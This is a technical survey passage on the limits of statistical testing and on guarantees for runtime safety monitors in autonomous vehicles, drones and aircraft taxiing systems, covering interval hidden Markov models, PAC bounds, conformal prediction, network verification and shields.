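Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this improvement to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures appear first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time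 grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much harm it does. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk, because it can change the network's output on inputs it used to handle correctly.

The failure probability of a redundant system depends on whether its components fail independently, which testing cannot establish in a reasonable time. Suppose three versions of a program each fail with probability $10^{-6}$ per run, run once per second, and vote on the result. If they fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about $10^{-2}$. If the versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million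 hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

### What prior knowledge can add

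These calculations use only test results, but engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini include this knowledge through Bayes' rule. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the observer's belief before the test. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they use $t_0/(t_0+t)$. This equals one half when $t = t_0$, so a median of a billion hours until the next failure requires a billion hours of testing.

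With $a = 1$, $b$ acts like hours of failure-free operation the observer credited to the system before the test. To claim a median of a million hours after testing for only 1,000, the observer must start with $b = 999{,}000$. The test then raises the median from 999,000 hours to a million, so almost all the confidence comes from the prior.

That belief needs evidence, and a good record for the development method gives only modest support. If all ten earlier projects met their target and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. Even this figure assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no established measure of similarity for software.

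In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who makes a claim about a failure probability with a stated degree of confidence. If the expert is 99 per cent sure that a monitor misses at most one failure in 100,000, in the worst case there is a 1 per cent chance that it misses every failure. The probability that it misses the next one could therefore be as high as about 0.01, a thousand times the claimed figure.

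The same reasoning applies to an assumed zero. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that an assumption $A$ holds and treating every case in which it does not as a failure. This gives

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \;\le\; P(\text{unsafe} \mid A) + \big(1 - P(A)\big)$$

The first term is zero for the earlier proof that assumes an alarm within three steps of every failure. If engineers are 99.9 per cent sure of that assumption, the bound is 0.001, and a better proof cannot reduce it.

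### What architecture can add

Some designs need much less testing. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's own figures include feasible tests, such as an expected test time of 16 days for their target when a system receives only one input per month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because real-time control software typically handles many inputs per second.

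Injecting faults can shorten the testing of a health monitor if the failures it has to detect are rare. Suppose a better navigation sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. To keep the unsafe selection rate to one in a billion hours, the monitor may miss at most one failure in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 injected faults without a miss. At one second per simulated fault, the test takes a little over eight hours, whereas testing the unsafe selection rate directly would take 340,000 years. But the engineers have to trust the sensor's failure rate and the realism of the simulated faults.

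In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and similarly noted that doubts about the test equipment and the procedure for judging each result right or wrong had become more important, because faster computers had made very long simulated test campaigns feasible. They also explained that the limit on what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence the claim requires, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

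A second channel can also help if it is simple enough that it may have no design faults. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* studies systems that stay safe as long as one of two channels works. Suppose a complex monitor misses one sensor failure in 10,000, and engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that a simple backup monitor has no design fault that could make it miss one. If doubt about the complex monitor's miss rate is unrelated to doubt about the backup's design, the probability that both monitors miss a failure is at most $10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$, apart from hardware breakdowns. The monitors' errors do not have to be independent, as they would if we multiplied two error rates, because a backup without faults never misses. But the 99.9 per cent has to come mainly from analysis of the backup's design, and the multiplication is invalid if, for example,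 both monitors rest on the same mistaken specification.

### Intervals in place of single probabilities

A learned model can also include the uncertainty in its probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn an interval hidden Markov model, which gives a range for each transition probability. Their monitor uses this model to estimate the risk that the system will violate a safety requirement within a set number of steps. They train the model on simulated paths through the system's true states, because those states are hidden during operation.

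Each interval starts as $[\epsilon,\, 1-\epsilon]$ for a small $\epsilon$. Suppose the data contain $N$ visits to a state, and $k$ of them lead to a particular next state. The program updates the lower end $I^{\downarrow}$ and the upper end $I^{\uparrow}$ of that transition's interval as follows:

$$I^{\downarrow} \leftarrow \frac{n\,I^{\downarrow} + k}{n + N}, \qquad I^{\uparrow} \leftarrow \frac{n\,I^{\uparrow} + k}{n + N}$$

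The strength $n$ is the number of observations that the old interval counts for, and it grows by $N$ after each update. The program keeps a high and a low value of $n$. It uses the high value if the new frequencies fit the current intervals and the low value if they do not, so that an interval that conflicts with new data is given less weight.

In the drone example, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and both strengths are 10. If the sensor fails in 10 of 1,000 observed steps, the interval for its failure probability becomes 0.0099 to 0.0198. If it never fails in 1,000 steps, the interval runs from about 0.000001 to 0.0099, and the lower end stays above zero however long the sensor works without failing.

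Skurka and colleagues assume that engineers already know which states and transitions exist, for example from Newtonian physics. Any transition the engineers leave out has probability zero, and the probability of an included transition never reaches zero. All the zeros in the learned model therefore come from the engineers' choice of structure, as expected from the argument about "never".

Low strengths make the intervals less cautious. With a strength of 1, the upper end after 300 trials without a miss is about 0.33 per cent, while a 95 per cent bound would be 1 per cent. Skurka and colleagues use low strengths so that the data affect the intervals quickly.

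### The worst-case risk estimate and its refinement

An interval HMM represents every ordinary HMM whose probabilities lie inside the intervals. The monitor reports the highest risk that any of them gives for the signals received. If the drone's failure probability is between 0.0099 and 0.0198 and the alarm's error rates are known, silence in the first step gives a worst-case belief in failure of about 0.001, twice the true value. If the alarm's error rates were intervals too, the worst case would have a high miss rate after silence and a low false-alarm rate after an alarm. The monitor may therefore use different HMMs for different signals.

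The program finds the maximum with the model-copying method of Junges and colleagues, treating each interval as a choice, which still takes polynomial time.

Some states occur so rarely in simulation that their intervals stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore add a refinement loop, which they call conformance testing:

1. The program samples sequences of signals from the system and computes the lowest and highest risk that the intervals allow for each.
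2. If the average gap between the two is below a chosen threshold, learning stops.
3. Otherwise, the program takes the sequences with wide gaps and picks states that the system might have been in when it produced them.
4. It runs new simulations from those states, updates the intervals and repeats the test.

The simulator must be able to start in any of these states. This is easy in software but hard with a real drone, because engineers would first have to break its sensor. A small gap in the stopping test means only that all HMMs inside the intervals give similar risks, but those risks could still be wrong.

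### How the learned monitors performed

Skurka and colleagues compared each learned monitor with an ideal one that computes the risk from the true HMM. The ideal monitor also makes mistakes, because the signals do not settle the true state. They ran each method ten times per benchmark and usually tested it on 500 signal sequences, or 200 for the largest models. In "coarse" variants, the learner did not receive some of the system's variables. The table summarises how often the interval monitor failed to raise an alarm on a dangerous sequence, compared with the ideal monitor:

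| Benchmark | States in full model | Signals received | Steps predicted | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 15 | 5 | Fewer than ideal; in the coarse variant, more at some alarm thresholds |
| Robot avoiding another, smaller | 1,001 | 10 | 20 | Fewer than ideal |
| Robot avoiding another, larger | 2,161 | 12 | 20 | Fewer than ideal, also in the coarse variant |
| Airport, small | 1,170 | 15 | 25 | Fewer than ideal, also in the coarse variant |
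| Airport, large | 10,760 | 125 | 35 | Risk estimates far from ideal |
| Airport, large with more sensor noise | 21,520 | 125 | 35 | No result within 12 hours; coarse variant far from ideal |

On the benchmarks that worked, the interval monitor's false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's, so its caution did not come from raising constant alarms. An ordinary HMM learned from the same amount of data was less cautious. On the smaller robot model, it underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences, though usually only slightly. Skurka and colleagues then built a model with regions that simulations rarely enter. On this model, the ordinary HMM sometimes rated highly dangerous sequences as low-risk, while the interval monitor overestimated the risk because its intervals were still wide.

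They also tested two monitors that learn directly from signals without a model of the system. One used regression and the other used conformal prediction, which calibrates predictions on held-out data. Both were less accurate, though Skurka and colleagues note that the conformal prediction monitor was designed for systems without random behaviour.

On the coarse version of the larger robot model, refinement produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference on the small airport model. For the full version of the larger robot model, learning took about 110 seconds with refinement and 220 seconds without it, compared with 9 seconds for an ordinary HMM. The interval monitor needed 20 milliseconds for each risk estimate, while the ordinary HMM needed 1.8. That is fast enough for many mode selectors, but this model has only 2,161 states.

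None of the methods learned a reasonable monitor for the two large airport models that finished. The interval monitor's estimates were still conservative, but they were far from the ideal ones. Skurka and colleagues suggest that they set the stopping threshold too high and that dangerous paths were too rare in the data. Dangerous paths are also rare in data from real systems, since a well-designed drone seldom fails.

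### When the true probability lies outside its interval

Skurka and colleagues prove that their monitor never reports less risk than the ideal monitor if the true HMM lies inside the learned intervals. The monitor takes the highest risk over a set of HMMs, so if the true one is in the set, the maximum is at least as high as the true risk. The proof does not apply if even one true probability lies outside its interval.

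They also prove that both ends of each interval converge to the true probability as the number of samples goes to infinity. An interval can converge this way and still exclude the true value at every finite sample size, for example if both ends stay below it as they approach.

The drone shows how likely this is. With a strength of 10, the interval's width is about $10/N$, while the typical sampling error in the observed frequency is about $0.1/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks much more slowly. With enough data, the interval becomes narrower than the error it is supposed to cover:

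| Observed steps | Interval if exactly 1 per cent of steps end in failure | Chance that the upper end is below the true 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0099 to 0.0198 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0110 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0101 | 38% |

With still more data, the chance approaches 50 per cent, the same as for an ordinary HMM. After 100,000 steps, the typical error is only about 3 per cent of the true value, which may not matter for choosing a mode. But a certificate stating that the monitor never underestimates the risk would be false after more than a third of such test campaigns. The monitors in the experiments were probably cautious because learning stopped while many of their intervals were still wide.

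### A missing state variable

More data also cannot correct a model that lacks a relevant variable. In the fault-tree example, the monitor's miss rate was 0.5 in fog, where 60 per cent of failures happened, and 0.05 in clear weather. A model with only the states "works" and "failed" learns the average miss rate of 0.32, and its interval shrinks around that value as data accumulates.

This average gives the correct risk for a single step. But fog usually lasts. If the weather stays the same for four steps and the monitor's errors are otherwise independent, the probability that it misses a failed sensor four times in a row is

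$$0.6 \times 0.5^4 + 0.4 \times 0.05^4 \approx 0.0375$$

The model that omits fog gives $0.32^4 \approx 0.0105$, less than a third of the true figure. An interval from 0.05 to 0.5 would cover both fog and clear weather and give a cautious answer. But the learning method narrows that interval as data arrive, because it treats the variation between the two conditions as random noise around a single probability.

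The coarse benchmarks test this kind of error. Skurka and colleagues note that their convergence results do not hold for these variants. In the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for a significant number of sequences, though for fewer than the ordinary HMM did. In the coarse versions of the larger robot model and the small airport model, its estimates stayed conservative, so a missing variable does not always lead to underestimated risk. Engineers cannot tell from the width of the intervals whether the risk is underestimated, because the width measures only how much data was used for learning.

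### Guarantees for a finite sample

A guarantee that is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, applies to a fixed amount of data. It states that an estimate is within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the probability that a random run is safe, *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

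$$C \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

independent runs. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 95 per cent confidence, this is 18,445 runs. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is about 1.8 million, while the $3/n$ bound needs only 3,000 runs if none of them fails. Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true probability is, and for rare failures this generality is expensive.

The runs also have to be long enough. The paper covers properties of infinite behaviour, such as never reaching an unsafe state, and uses the system's recurrence time to decide how long to watch each run. Stopping early adds a further error of up to $\epsilon$. Engineers have to know or bound the recurrence time.

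*Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (Plambeck, Salamati et al., 2025) presents a method for learning which input sequences keep a system safe. A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine whose output depends on its state and its input. The method collects safe input sequences, checks which inputs in each are irrelevant to safety, and counts the safe sequences found. If it finds $x_S$ safe sequences, the result has confidence of at least $1 - 1/h$ when the initial sample contains at least $2h(x_S + \ln h)$ sequences.

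The guarantee requires a deterministic system, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. It also requires that all input sequences are equally likely, that an observer can see whether each run ended safely, and that every answer to a query is correct. The drone is not deterministic, because its sensor fails at random, and an observer cannot always see whether a run ended safely, because the flight log does not show whether the sensor had failed.

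Plambeck and colleagues tested the method on a model of a car with a lane-keeping system. The driver steers left, right or straight at each step, and the run is safe if the car ends inside its lane boundaries. With 1,000 initial samples, they obtained these results:

| Steps | Confidence | Learned probability of safety | Safe share of 1,000 random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
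| 4 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

With ten steps there are 59,049 possible sequences. The method found only 988 safe ones and counted all the others as unsafe, which explains the estimate of 0.02. The confidence of about zero correctly reflects how unreliable that estimate is. The simple share in the last column is a better estimate here. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 independent random sequences give an estimate within about 4.3 percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence, however long the sequences are. But counting outcomes does not show which sequences are unsafe, and an engineer would need to know that to repair the design.

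These bounds rely on independent runs, but the steps in a single long flight log depend on one another. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) discusses bounds for Markov data that contain the pseudo-spectral gap, a measure of how quickly the system's past stops affecting its future. The gap is usually unknown, so engineers must estimate it from the same data. Even a perfect estimate would not help much with the drone's sensor, because a failed sensor stays failed. One flight therefore contains at most one failure, and engineers need many separate flights to learn how often failures occur.

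PAC bounds can also cover a whole learned model. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) learns a Markov chain from plain frequencies and keeps sampling until it has enough visits to every state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the probability of any property it checks is then within $\epsilon$ of the true one. A learned probability of zero therefore means that the true probability is at most $\epsilon$, with the same confidence.

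Engineers could give an interval HMM the same kind of guarantee by choosing intervals wide enough to contain all the true probabilities at once with 95 per cent confidence. The proof of caution would then apply with that confidence. The larger robot model has 2,161 states and 8,667 transitions. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating every probability to within 0.01 would require about 64,000 visits to each state, or about 138 million simulated steps in total, even if the simulator can start in any state. The guarantee would still depend on the list of transitions being complete.

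## Guarantees when a neural network judges health

The drone's health monitor outputs only alarm or silence, so a miss rate and a false-alarm rate describe it completely. For a neural network that judges a vehicle's condition from camera images, a hidden Markov model would require the probability of every possible image in every health state. Nobody can write these down, because an image of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours contains 216,000 numbers. Engineers can still include such a network in a proof by measuring how often it is wrong, by making it output a set of possible states instead of one, or by analysing its arithmetic.

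### An error table in place of the camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) studies TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a controller then steers straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. A network that estimates health instead of position poses the same problem, because the controller acts on the estimate while safety depends on the true state.

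The team divided distance into five ranges and heading into three. They ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and counted its outputs. The table shows the result for heading:

| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

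These percentages replace both the camera and the network in a Markov model. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true state, looks up the controller's action and moves the aircraft. A model checker then calculates the probability of leaving the safe range. The model's size depends on the number of states, not the number of neurons, so a calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

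In the published model, two errors in a row can push the aircraft's heading past its limit. An aircraft that is centred and straight turns right in the first step with probability 0.27, usually because the network outputs "left". It is then right of the line and heading right. With probability 0.037, the controller turns right again, mostly because the network outputs "centred" and "left", and the heading exceeds its limit. The aircraft therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit within two steps.

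The method builds on DeepDECS, in which Calinescu and colleagues search for a controller with a safety guarantee instead of checking an existing one. They also use the results of network verification in the search.

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that checks each image before the controller uses the network's estimate. It applies rules about the values of certain neurons, which the team extracted from cases where the network was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it aborts or enters a fail-safe mode, so the guard acts as a simple mode selector. About 82 per cent of the images passed. Accuracy on these was 76 per cent for heading and 66 per cent for distance, compared with 70 and 62 per cent without the guard. In the two-step example, the guard reduces the probability of exceeding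 the heading limit to about 0.4 per cent.

The model assumes that each new image passes or fails the check independently of the others, which gives three failures in a row a probability of about 0.6 per cent. Lasting glare could make such a run far more likely, and the error table also does not account for a network's tendency to repeat its mistakes.

The zero in the table is an estimate from data. The network never output "right" for the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, but the $3/n$ bound still allows that error in up to 0.14 per cent of cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data. Their calculation also did not finish within two hours when it covered more than four steps.

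### When the light changes

The analysis assumes that the test images represent those in operation and that conditions do not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives parts of TaxiNet's error table for bright and dark conditions. Among the four outputs shown for a centred, straight aircraft, the network was right on 964 of 1,056 bright images but only 499 of 1,147 dark ones, where its most common output was wrong.

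The paper therefore uses a separate table for each condition and looks for a risk limit $\epsilon$ that holds however the conditions alternate. Let the vector $x$ hold the probability of each position at the start of a stretch of taxiing. For condition $i$, the vector $b_i$ holds the chance of an error from each position, and the matrix $A_i$ holds the chances of ending in each safe position. A solver assumes that $x \cdot b_i \le \epsilon$ for every condition and checks whether the same inequalities hold for

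$$x' = \frac{x A_i}{1 - x \cdot b_i}$$

which is the distribution of positions after a stretch without an error. If they do, an aircraft that starts within the limit stays within it in every later stretch, whatever the order of bright and dark. If the check fails, the program tries a higher $\epsilon$. The proof covers only conditions that have a table, so snow or a dirty lens would need new measurements.

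### Sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose a network gives a likelihood for each of the drone's health states, "works" and "failed". The score of a state is one minus its likelihood, so a high score means a poor fit. Engineers take $n$ calibration cases that the network did not see in training and calculate the score of the true state in each. They choose a miss rate $\alpha$ and use the $k$-th smallest score as a threshold, with

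$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In operation, the set contains every state whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5 per cent, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.9, the set includes every state the network gives a likelihood of at least 0.1. If the network gives "failed" a likelihood of 0.04, the set is {works} and the drone continues. If that likelihood is 0.3, the set is {works, failed} and the drone lands.

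The proof needs the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the true state in the new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, ignoring ties. The set misses the true state only if that rank is above $k$, so

$$P(\text{true state in set}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

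In the example this is exactly 95 out of 100. The proof does not require an accurate network. With a poor network, the set often contains both states and the drone lands often, but the coverage (the share of sets that contain the truth) is the same.

### Why average coverage can hide every failure

The 95 per cent is an average over working and failed sensors, and in the drone's first step only one sensor in a hundred has failed. A monitor that always outputs {works} would therefore meet the target and miss every failure.

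Engineers can prevent this by setting the threshold for "failed" using only calibration cases with failed sensors. The guarantee then limits the miss rate among failures. Since $k$ cannot exceed $n$, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in a thousand requires at least 999 of these cases.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With 99 cases and a target of 95 per cent, there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that the finished monitor's true coverage is below 90 per cent. An authority that certifies one monitor would want a larger calibration set or a stricter target.

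A change of conditions breaks exchangeability. Suppose engineers calibrate with sensors that failed in clear weather and achieve 95 per cent coverage. If 60 per cent of real failures happen in fog, where the set misses half of them, coverage among failures drops to

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

A rare fault that is absent from the calibration data can be worse, because the network may give "failed" a likelihood near zero every time the fault occurs, and the guarantee does not limit how often that happens. Adding more calibration cases from clear weather, or with familiar faults, would not help.

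### Predicting danger from noisy signals

*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) presents a neural network that predicts from a short sequence of incomplete, noisy measurements whether a system will reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. The method combines conformal prediction with a detector for the network's errors. A Simplex decision module could use the prediction to decide when to switch to its fallback controller. The paper compares a network that predicts danger directly from the measurements with a two-step version that first reconstructs the system's true states.

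The error detector uses a p-value for each answer, "safe" and "danger". An answer's p-value is roughly the share of calibration cases in which the true answer fitted the network's output at least as badly as this answer does. A low p-value for the predicted answer means the input is unlike the calibration data, and a high p-value for the other answer means the network cannot separate the two answers. A simple classifier learns from the network's past mistakes which combinations of p-values indicate an error, and it rejects predictions with those combinations.

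Cairoli and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, including a pendulum on a cart, three connected water tanks and a helicopter. The two-step network was right for about 98 per cent or more of the sequences on these three systems. On 10,000 pendulum sequences, it missed 91 dangers. The detector rejected 81 of these predictions and failed to flag the other 10. It rejected about 1,000 predictions in total, but only 144 of them were wrong, so a selector that lands at every rejection would often land needlessly. On three of the other systems, the detector caught every error.

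These test sequences were independent of one another, but a real monitor receives overlapping sequences from a single run, which are not exchangeable. When Cairoli and colleagues trained and tested on overlapping sequences, coverage stayed between 93 and 96 per cent, close to the target of 95. But the two-step network's accuracy on the pendulum fell from 98 to 91 per cent, and the detector rejected 31 per cent of its predictions. The stable coverage is unsurprising because the calibration and test data came from hundreds of separate runs of the same simulator, so the overall mix of cases hardly changed. It is therefore weak evidence that coverage would hold for a monitor that meets new conditions.

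Cairoli and colleagues also simulated an anomaly by raising the variance of the sensor noise. In the water-tank model, accuracy fell and the detector caught a smaller share of the errors, but it rejected more predictions. They suggest using a rising rejection rate as a warning that something has changed. An operator could monitor this rate in flight, when nobody knows which predictions are wrong.

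### Proofs about the network itself

Network verification proves a property of a network's output for every input in some region. A common property is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every input $x$ that differs from a given input $x_0$ by at most a radius $r$ in each component. A program can prove this by calculating the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer.

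Consider an invented network with one hidden neuron. Its inputs are the drop in a sensor's voltage, $v$, and the disagreement between two position estimates, $d$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if

$$3 \max(0,\; v + d - 0.2) - 1 > 0$$

For the reading $v = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$ with a radius of 0.05, the sum $v + d$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The hidden neuron's value then lies between 0 and 0.2, and the output lies between −1 and −0.4, so no input in this region raises an alarm. In a large network, the calculated ranges usually exceed the true ranges by more with each layer, as the boxes do in reachability analysis, so a proof may fail even if the label never changes.

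The proof shows that the network gives similar readings the same label, but that label may be wrong. Even a network that outputs "works" for every input is robust everywhere. A sensor may fail in a way that keeps its voltage normal and makes both position estimates wrong by the same amount. If the network labels this sensor "works", the proof shows that it makes the same mistake for every similar reading.

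To prove that the labels are correct, engineers would need a formal definition of the inputs a failed sensor produces. They might have one for a few voltages, but nobody has one for images. Robustness also covers only small changes. Fog may alter almost every pixel by more than $r$, which puts the foggy image outside the region the program checked.

Verification also has practical limits. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not use standard robustness tools on TaxiNet because it outputs numbers instead of labels and contains a type of neuron that complicates the analysis. They also had no access to its training data. They note that proofs covering both a network and the vehicle it controls exist for systems with few sensor readings but become intractable when the inputs are images. Cairoli and colleagues chose a statistical error detector partly because verification scales poorly to large networks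 and supports only certain network types.

Engineers can still use a robustness check as a run-time guard if it is fast enough. The network may be more accurate on inputs that pass, which engineers could test by compiling a separate error table for those inputs. The guarantee for the whole system would then depend on that table and on how well the test images represent those the system will encounter in operation.

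### A shield built on sets of states

A shield is a filter that removes actions or modes judged too risky before the system can choose them. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built one for a vehicle whose network is sometimes wrong. They first assume the vehicle knows its true state $s$. For each action $a$, they calculate $\sigma(s, a)$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the vehicle takes that action and then makes the safest possible choices. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most $\lambda$.

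In operation, conformal prediction supplies a set of states $C$ instead of the true one, and the shield allows only the actions that it would allow in every state in the set:

$$\hat{\Delta}(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \{\, a : \sigma(s, a) \le \lambda \,\}$$

This is the rule for belief supports, with a tolerance of $\lambda$ instead of zero. But a belief support always contains the true state if the health model is correct, while a conformal set may miss it with probability $\alpha$.

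Some conformal methods can also output an empty set. In one of Cairoli and colleagues' benchmarks, 95.6 per cent of the sets contained the truth and the same percentage contained exactly one answer, which suggests that the rest were empty. This can happen when a network is more accurate than the target coverage, because the method then leaves out some correct answers to bring coverage down to the target. Applied literally, the shield's rule allows every action when the set is empty, because the set contains no state that would rule one out. Engineers therefore have to assign the most cautious mode to this case.

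Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway. They collected 5,500 images and used about 825 for calibration. The robot's position had 15 possible states, and each steering command took effect correctly 90 per cent of the time. They measured how often the network output each set of states, then used these rates in a Markov model to calculate outcomes for up to 30 steps. They used coverage targets of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent and values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3.

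Higher coverage made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. It also produced larger sets, for which the shield more often allowed no action. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck and end the run there. A shield that used only the network's single best guess never got stuck in their model. The conformal shield was more likely than this simpler one to complete the run at 95 per cent coverage, but less likely at higher coverage. Getting stuck also lowers the failure rate, because a run that has ended cannot fail later. Stopping may well be safe for a robot on a taxiway, but the drone over the lake has no comparable safe option.

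### How a tolerance per step adds up

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for a whole run, but only for a vehicle that always knows its true state. If it starts in a state with an allowed action and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $N$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^{N}$$

Here $\lambda$ limits the risk that remains if the vehicle acts as safely as possible after the present action. It does not limit the risk of the run, because the shield allows the same $\lambda$ again in the next step without subtracting the risk already taken. Suppose a vehicle always has a safe action and a risky one that causes harm with probability $\lambda$. The shield allows the risky action every time, since the safe one will be available afterwards. A vehicle that always takes the risky action reaches the bound exactly:

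| Tolerance λ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk below $p$ over $N$ steps, engineers need a per-step tolerance of roughly $p/N$. Even the strictest tolerance in the experiments, 0.1, only bounds the total risk at 96 per cent over 30 steps, which is of little use to a certifier.

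The assumption about getting stuck is also strong. Scarbro and colleagues construct an example in which an allowed action leads almost certainly to a state with no allowed action, so there is no general limit on how often a system gets stuck. They suggest that a stuck system could abort or hand control to a person, and that designers should calculate before deployment how often it will get stuck.

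No such theorem exists yet for an imperfect network. Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that each allowed action has a risk of at most $\lambda$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. One obstacle is that the shield changes which positions the robot visits, so the images in operation are not exchangeable with calibration images from unshielded driving. They propose collecting new images with the shield active, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work. The chance of at least one miss would also grow with the number of steps. At 99.5 per cent coverage, if misses are independent, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one set in 100 steps omits the true state.

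### Keeping one limit for a whole run

A shield can keep the risk of a whole run within a limit only if it accounts for risks already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a system that makes two choices in a row, each between a cautious and a risky action. The chance of harm is 10 per cent if both choices are cautious, 19 per cent if one is risky and 27.1 per cent if both are. With a limit of 20 per cent, the shield may allow the second risky action only if the first choice was cautious. A common type of shield compares each action only with the safest one available at that moment. Each risky action here adds at most 9 percentage points, so a shield that allows 9 extra points per choice would permit both and exceed the limit.

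Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a system reaches place A or place B with equal probability. Each place offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the limit is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the harmful action at only one of the places meets the limit, but a policy that takes it at both is certain to cause harm. The shield can detect which place the system has reached but not what the policy would have done at the other. It must therefore either allow the harmful action at both places, which lets theеsecond policy break the limit, or block it at one or both, which interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

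One safe solution is a "pessimistic" shield, which assumes the most dangerous behaviour in every situation that did not occur. In the experiments, it allowed little more than the safest actions. A better solution starts with the safest actions and adds permissions one at a time. After each addition, a program recalculates the worst-case risk of the whole run and keeps the permission only if the risk stays within the limit. The permissions can come from logs or from the system's own earlier runs.

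The shield must not add permissions during a run. If it did, it could allow the harmful action on reaching A in one run, because it has not allowed the one at B, and allow the harmful action on reaching B in another run, because it has not allowed the one at A. Each choice looks safe by itself, but together they make harm certain. Heck and colleagues' online version therefore updates only between runs.

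They tested the shields on several models, including a delivery drone that flies among obstacles and other drones. A controller trained without regard to safety crashed with probability 24 per cent. The table gives the crash probability with each shield, followed by the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed:

| Limit for the whole run | Safest actions only | Fixed tolerance per step | Permissions from earlier runs | Permissions from logs |
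|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%; 21% | 0.1%; 21% | 0.9%; 21% | 1.0%; 22% |
| 5% | 0%; 21% | 0.1%; 21% | 4.9%; 25% | 5.0%; 26% |
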